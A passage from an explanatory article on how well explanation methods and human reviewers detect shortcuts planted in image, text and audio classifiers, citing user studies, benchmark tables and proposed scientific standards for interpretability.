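Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of 1.5 − r. If r is 0.8, the artifact should get a share of at least 70%, because a real model may learn less than the maximum from the birds. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed this pattern only for watermarks. The size of a bright patch therefore doesn't reliably indicate how serious a shortcut is.

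### Word shortcuts in BERT and an older network

Results for text depend heavily on details that a developer might never think to check. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and online comments to create three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one word determined the label. In another, that word counted only if a second word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label.

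The researchers trained BERT-based classifiers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, on a mixture of normal and altered texts. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with the shortcut. Classifiers that had never seen the shortcut scored 50%, so the ones trained on it must have relied on the planted words.

The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, counting only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut. Each range covers nine tests (three shortcuts in each of three datasets).

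| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder words as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradient, which gives each word a list of numbers that a developer has to reduce to one score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length worked almost perfectly for BERT. Averaging the numbers lets positive and negative values cancel out, and Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the poor results that Pezeshkpour and colleagues got with one-word shortcuts in film reviews.

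A method that works on a simple shortcut can fail on a slightly harder one. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every one-word shortcut but only 35% of the planted words in one of the two-word tests. A score of 0.5 on a two-word shortcut can mean one word ranks at the top and the other far down the list. A developer who then inserted only the top-ranked word would see no effect and might drop a correct suspicion.

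Attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word, did even worse. Zhou and colleagues changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Yet in one training run the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

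### False alarms

An explanation can also point to a shortcut that the model does not use. In the dog photographs, heatmaps from normal models were about as similar to an ideal heatmap highlighting only the tag as heatmaps from spurious models were.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
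| Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the heatmaps of the normal models were even slightly closer to the ideal than those of the spurious models, so a bright tag in such a heatmap is almost no evidence that the model relies on the tag. The gap was wider for hands, where the spurious models scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the normal models 0.46 to 0.61.

Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal values for the tag, but also the highest false-alarm values. This may be because its heatmaps depend more on the image than on what the model has learned, as the 2020 study suggests: they changed little when the model's weights were randomized. A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight it for any model.

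Other experiments produced false alarms. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built models with known relative feature importance and found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance. Zhou and colleagues tested models that select a few words from a text and classify it from those words alone. When only the articles (words such as "the") in one half of a review predicted the label, the models also selected articles from the other half. TCAV did better in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where it did not falsely link the normal models to the planted marks.

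False alarms matter most when defects are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a tag, and heatmaps raise suspicion about 9 of these and 54 of the 90 sound models. Only 14% of the suspected models would be defective. This is tolerable for a tag, because a developer can paste it onto other images to test whether the model relies on it. It is a bigger problem for features that are hard to insert, such as the overall style of a hospital's images.

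### What people notice

In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Model | Median with gradient | Median with SmoothGrad | Median with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
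| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said that the heatmaps for the background model had not highlighted what they expected, so many did notice a problem, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that it predicted the wrong breeds. When a shortcut works, the predictions are correct and that cue disappears. The cue is also less useful to people who do not know the subject. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study cannot show how much the heatmaps helped.

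The 2022 study did include a group that saw no explanations. The study's 200 participants also rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers randomly chose whom to warn about possible spurious signals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
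| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had received no warning, because none of these groups clearly rejected the spurious model. However, the spurious model's median rating was 4 among those who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw one, a significant difference for all three methods. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4. The explanations may therefore have helped people tell the two models apart, though not enough to make them reject the spurious one.

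This more hopeful reading calls for caution. Influence functions also lowered the normal model's median rating, so they may only have made people more sceptical overall. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. Some groups rated the normal model significantly differently from the group without explanations, even though the medians were all 4. People who had a warning but no explanation gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one, which is probably noise.

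A middling rating of 3 could be enough to expose the tag if any doubt leads to an insertion test, but if the reviewer only decides whether to sign off, the model might well be released.

The participants were not typical of the people who approve medical models. Only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Experts might do better, but the graduate students who looked for artifacts in film reviews, with a tool designed for the purpose, found only about half of them. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a study in which people could see the weight of every variable in a simple house-price model but still struggled to spot its mistakes, a problem that a more accurate heatmap would not solve.

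These results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, in which LIME's explanations led most students to mention snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues had asked the students directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and snow, unlike a faint blur, is easy to guess and see.

Newer user studies do little to settle whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who haven't been warned about it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) covers an experiment with 1,150 online workers, in which one task was to detect bias in a classifier of wolves and huskies. It reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's answers than having no explanation. That is a reason not to add heatmaps to a review just in case they help, although predicting a model's answers is a different task from deciding whether to release it.

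*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark suspicious concepts in models that explain their answers through words or image patches. The instructions described shortcut learning, gave the wolf and snow as an example and told participants to look for irrelevant concepts. The researchers had also added some potentially spurious concepts to one model's list. This is a sensible way to clean up a model, but it cannot show what people would notice without being told to look.

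### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier instead of a person to judge the explanations. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

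The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

1 − D(explanations of clean models, explanations of spurious models)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy instead because their classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold. Unlike structural similarity, the score can be used to compare heatmaps, training-data attribution and concepts directly.

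The table gives scores for heatmaps made with integrated gradients on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. The last column includes only images that had no artifact and did not belong to the class linked to it.

| Dataset | Artifact | All images | Unrelated images without the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 |
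| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in the 3dshapes heatmaps for unrelated images, yet the classifier was almost always right. This is good evidence that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when the image lacks the artifact, and it weakens the claim that a developer must inspect a tagged image.

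This result doesn't show that the method can find an unknown shortcut. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each artifact, using explanations from 70 models with that artifact. A developer who could do that would already know about the artifact. A more informative test would be to train a classifier on squares and stripes and try it on noise. If models that rely on any shortcut share some general trace, such as having learned less about the shapes, the method might transfer. Otherwise, it would have to cover each possible artifact in advance.

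### Automated search

Clustering and automated search are better suited to finding unexpected shortcuts because they do not need examples of the shortcut. SpRAy exposed the padding around aeroplane photographs after researchers had looked through the heatmaps and missed it. Goodfire's search of the Dolci preference data found invented links and strange fan fiction that nobody would have thought to test for. These discoveries show that explanation tools can do more than confirm what people already suspect.

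Published examples of shortcuts found with explanation tools do not show how often the tools succeed, because nobody can count the shortcuts they missed. When researchers plant the shortcuts themselves, they can calculate a success rate, and the results are mixed. Delzer and Bender often had trouble finding shortcuts with SpRAy, even though they already knew what they were looking for.

A search can describe a harmful shortcut less clearly than a milder one. The audio search by Bolaños and colleagues, published in September 2026, gave a vague description of only one of the four shortcuts its classifiers had learned, the wind in recordings of birds. Without the wind, the bird classifier's score fell by 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for the applause classifier without laughter.

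One of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, gave the expected answer for all ten classifiers, which was better than the vote among all six. A developer without an answer key could not have known which model to trust. The search also listed "crowd noise" for applause, which the researchers had not planted, and 21 of the 30 clips did have crowd-related labels. Nobody removed the crowd noise to check whether the classifier relied on it, so that reliance is only suspected.

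A person still has to judge the search's results, but reading a list that includes "laughter" is much easier than comparing heatmaps. The search examined 30 clips per class, so it could miss a sound that occurred in only a few clips.

### Scientific standards for explanations

Lee, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) that explanations could become a proper way of evaluating models if they met three standards. A claim about a model must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must also be reproducible across training runs and kinds of data, and it must predict how the model will behave on new inputs. They judged four families of method against these standards.

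| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues also say that detecting spurious correlations remains a significant challenge. Their example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male. A unit in its network might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and testing it on similar sentences could not show which. The same difficulty arose with the cows that appeared only on grass.

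Their paper makes an argument without running an experiment, so the ratings reflect the researchers' reading of earlier work. The table also leaves out gradient-based heatmaps, training-data attribution and clustering. Still, the measured results mostly support the paper's pessimism. Attention weights barely highlighted the articles in the beer reviews, and attribution scores changed with the type of network and how the numbers were combined.

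Recent automated searches produce claims that are easier to falsify. Anyone can add or remove laughter to test the claim that "the classifier uses laughter to recognise applause". No other team has repeated the audio search on new classifiers, so these searches have not yet been shown to be reproducible.

### Testing the whole check

An alternative to searching for every feature a model should not use is to specify the ones it should. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) proposes having an expert annotate a small set of examples with the correct answers and the features that matter, then updating the model to match both. In an X-ray, for example, the expert can mark the bones without having thought of a tag as a possible shortcut. The approach is less promising for a shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the bones, such as blur, because marking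 the right region would not exclude it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers who want to keep using heatmaps first train models that are certain to rely on known features, then check that the planned explanation method highlights those features. With this check, a developer would have learned not to average gradients for BERT.

A dry run can also include the reviewers. A developer could plant a different artifact in each of several copies of the dataset, train a model on each copy, and mix these models with clean ones. Reviewers who don't know which models are defective would inspect them all in the usual way. This would test all four assumptions at once and measure both false alarms and misses.

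The number of models limits what such a test can establish. If the reviewers caught ten out of ten planted shortcuts, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The miss rate may be higher for shortcuts nobody suspected, because somebody had to think of the planted ones.
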